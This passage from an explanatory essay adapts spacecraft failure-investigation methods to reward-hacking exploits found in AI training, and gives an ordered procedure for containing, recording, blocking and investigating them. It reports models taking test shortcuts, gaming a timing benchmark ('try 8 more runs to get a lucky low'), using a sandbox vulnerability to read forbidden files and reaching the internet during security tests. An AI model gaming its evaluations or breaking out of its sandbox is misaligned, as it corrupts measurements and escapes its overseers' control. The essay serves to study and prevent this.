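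They looked for milder examples in training and found them in roughly 2 to 4 percent of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. Most involved a shortcut, such as deciding that the tests wouldn't check something. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding the habit. They also tested finished models in 12 simulated scenarios and had another model score their biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6.

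Adding more training environments designed to teach good behavior reduced biased reasoning, so Anthropic thinks such changes may explain part of the improvement, but it reports no definitive root cause. It wasn't tracking the behavior closely while the scores fell, so the improvement was a side effect of changes it made for other reasons. This would be a 4 on JPL's scale, because the cause is unknown and nobody can be sure the improvement will last.

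Companies also report incidents in system cards, which they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes an outside tester seeing the model use a sandbox vulnerability to read files it should not have been able to reach. The company rates the incident as low severity. This type of rating is similar to JPL's effect rating. With a second rating for the cause and the fix, readers would also know how likely such an incident is to happen again.

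### An order of action

The following order lets a team stop an exploit quickly without giving up the chance to explain it.

1. *Contain.* Take the affected environment out of training. Pause the whole run if the exploit could harm other systems or if the flaw may be in a shared component. The Goddard procedures from 1996 list useful considerations for the second decision: how many failures have occurred and how serious they are, how quickly the team expects to find the cause, what continuing might damage, and what stopping would cost.
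2. *Record.* Save the agent, the environment, the random seeds and the full episodes before anyone changes anything. Goddard's engineers had to file a report within 24 hours. Leitner tells them to stop work and write down the state of the hardware, software and test equipment, and doesn't allow troubleshooting until they have done so.
3. *Block.* Use the narrowest patch that reliably stops the exploit, or a penalty if no patch is practical. Label it as temporary, with the name of the person responsible for reviewing it.
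4. *Investigate for a fixed time.* Start with the tests that offer the best chance of an answer per hour. Leitner recommends agreeing on a date for a draft report at the beginning, and actively looking for evidence against the leading explanation.
5. *Decide about the agent.* Withdraw the affected scores immediately. This doesn't have to wait until the team knows whether the agent meant to cheat, because NIST points out that an unintended solution can make a measurement invalid whatever the model understood. Then choose whether to keep the agent, retrain it, return to a checkpoint or discard it.
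6. *Publish.* Describe the trigger, the versions of the software, the patch and the tests, even if the cause is still unknown. For unresolved failures, Leitner recommends stating why the case is unresolved, what the investigators tried, which explanations remain possible and what risk is left.

Developers should be willing to reopen an unexplained case after publication. NASA (2009) describes how JPL and a contractor went back over a mission's red-flag reports and unverified failures after launch, to see what they might mean for the spacecraft's return to Earth. A team should likewise review an unexplained exploit before training a stronger agent in the same environment, because that agent may find a way around the old block.

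#### Does blocking first destroy the evidence?

Hecht warns that changing a test setup too early can leave a failure permanently unexplained. Even unplugging a connector can destroy evidence if nobody first checked whether it was properly plugged in. On this view, a team that blocks an exploit before investigating it can no longer run the most important experiment.

This is a serious problem with hardware, but with software the team can usually make an exact copy of the environment, patch the original and experiment on the copy. This is why the team records the environment before blocking the exploit. Containment also needs some care, because shutting down a program erases its working memory. Pausing the program instead gives the team time to save that memory too.

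Some software environments are also impossible to copy. A live website changes, and a company that hosts a grader online may update it without notice. In such cases the team should keep the agent away from other systems and run its most informative tests before applying the block. If delay would be dangerous, the team should apply the block anyway and accept that it may never find the cause.

Thorough records also help when investigators miss something the first time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the internet during a security test, and reported three incidents. It found a fourth while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The company could not have done this if it had kept only the transcripts that looked suspicious at the time.

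#### Can anyone afford to investigate at this scale?

Investigating every flagged environment is not practical. If a company has 5,000 training environments and flags 10 percent of them, spending 40 hours on each flagged one would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. By then the company would have replaced most of the environments.

Many flaws need no investigation, because anyone who reads the transcript or the code can see what went wrong. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, describes the model timing the same code repeatedly to get a fast result. The model's notes included the words "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low." The summary also reports that Anthropic used software to condense several hundred thousand training transcripts for review, so people didn't have to read them all.

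If 5 percent of the 500 flagged environments needed a full investigation, the total would fall to 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. That percentage comes from spacecraft, and the figure for training environments could be much higher. Exploits that involve the same component can share one investigation, which would reduce the total further.

The weakness of this approach is that the team must decide which exploits matter before knowing their causes. An exploit that looks trivial may come from a flaw in code that hundreds of environments use. As a safeguard, the team can investigate a few low-priority cases chosen at random. If it investigated 20 and found no shared flaw, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of the remaining low-priority cases had a shared flaw that an investigation would find.

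Checking many environments for one particular flaw is much cheaper. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses the bug that exposed the model's written reasoning to training, which affected 8 percent of environments. The post speculates that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught it. If each sample has an 8 percent chance of showing the bug, the chance that at least one does is

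$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%,$$

and even 30 samples would give a 92 percent chance.

Checking other environments for the same flaw works only if the person checking knows what to look for. With an unexplained exploit, the team doesn't yet know the flaw, but it has the trigger. It can adapt the trigger to other environments that use the same code and see whether the score jumps there too. A jump would strongly suggest a shared flaw and justify a longer investigation. If the score didn't jump, the flaw might still be there, because a trigger that depends on exact timing may fail in a different environment.
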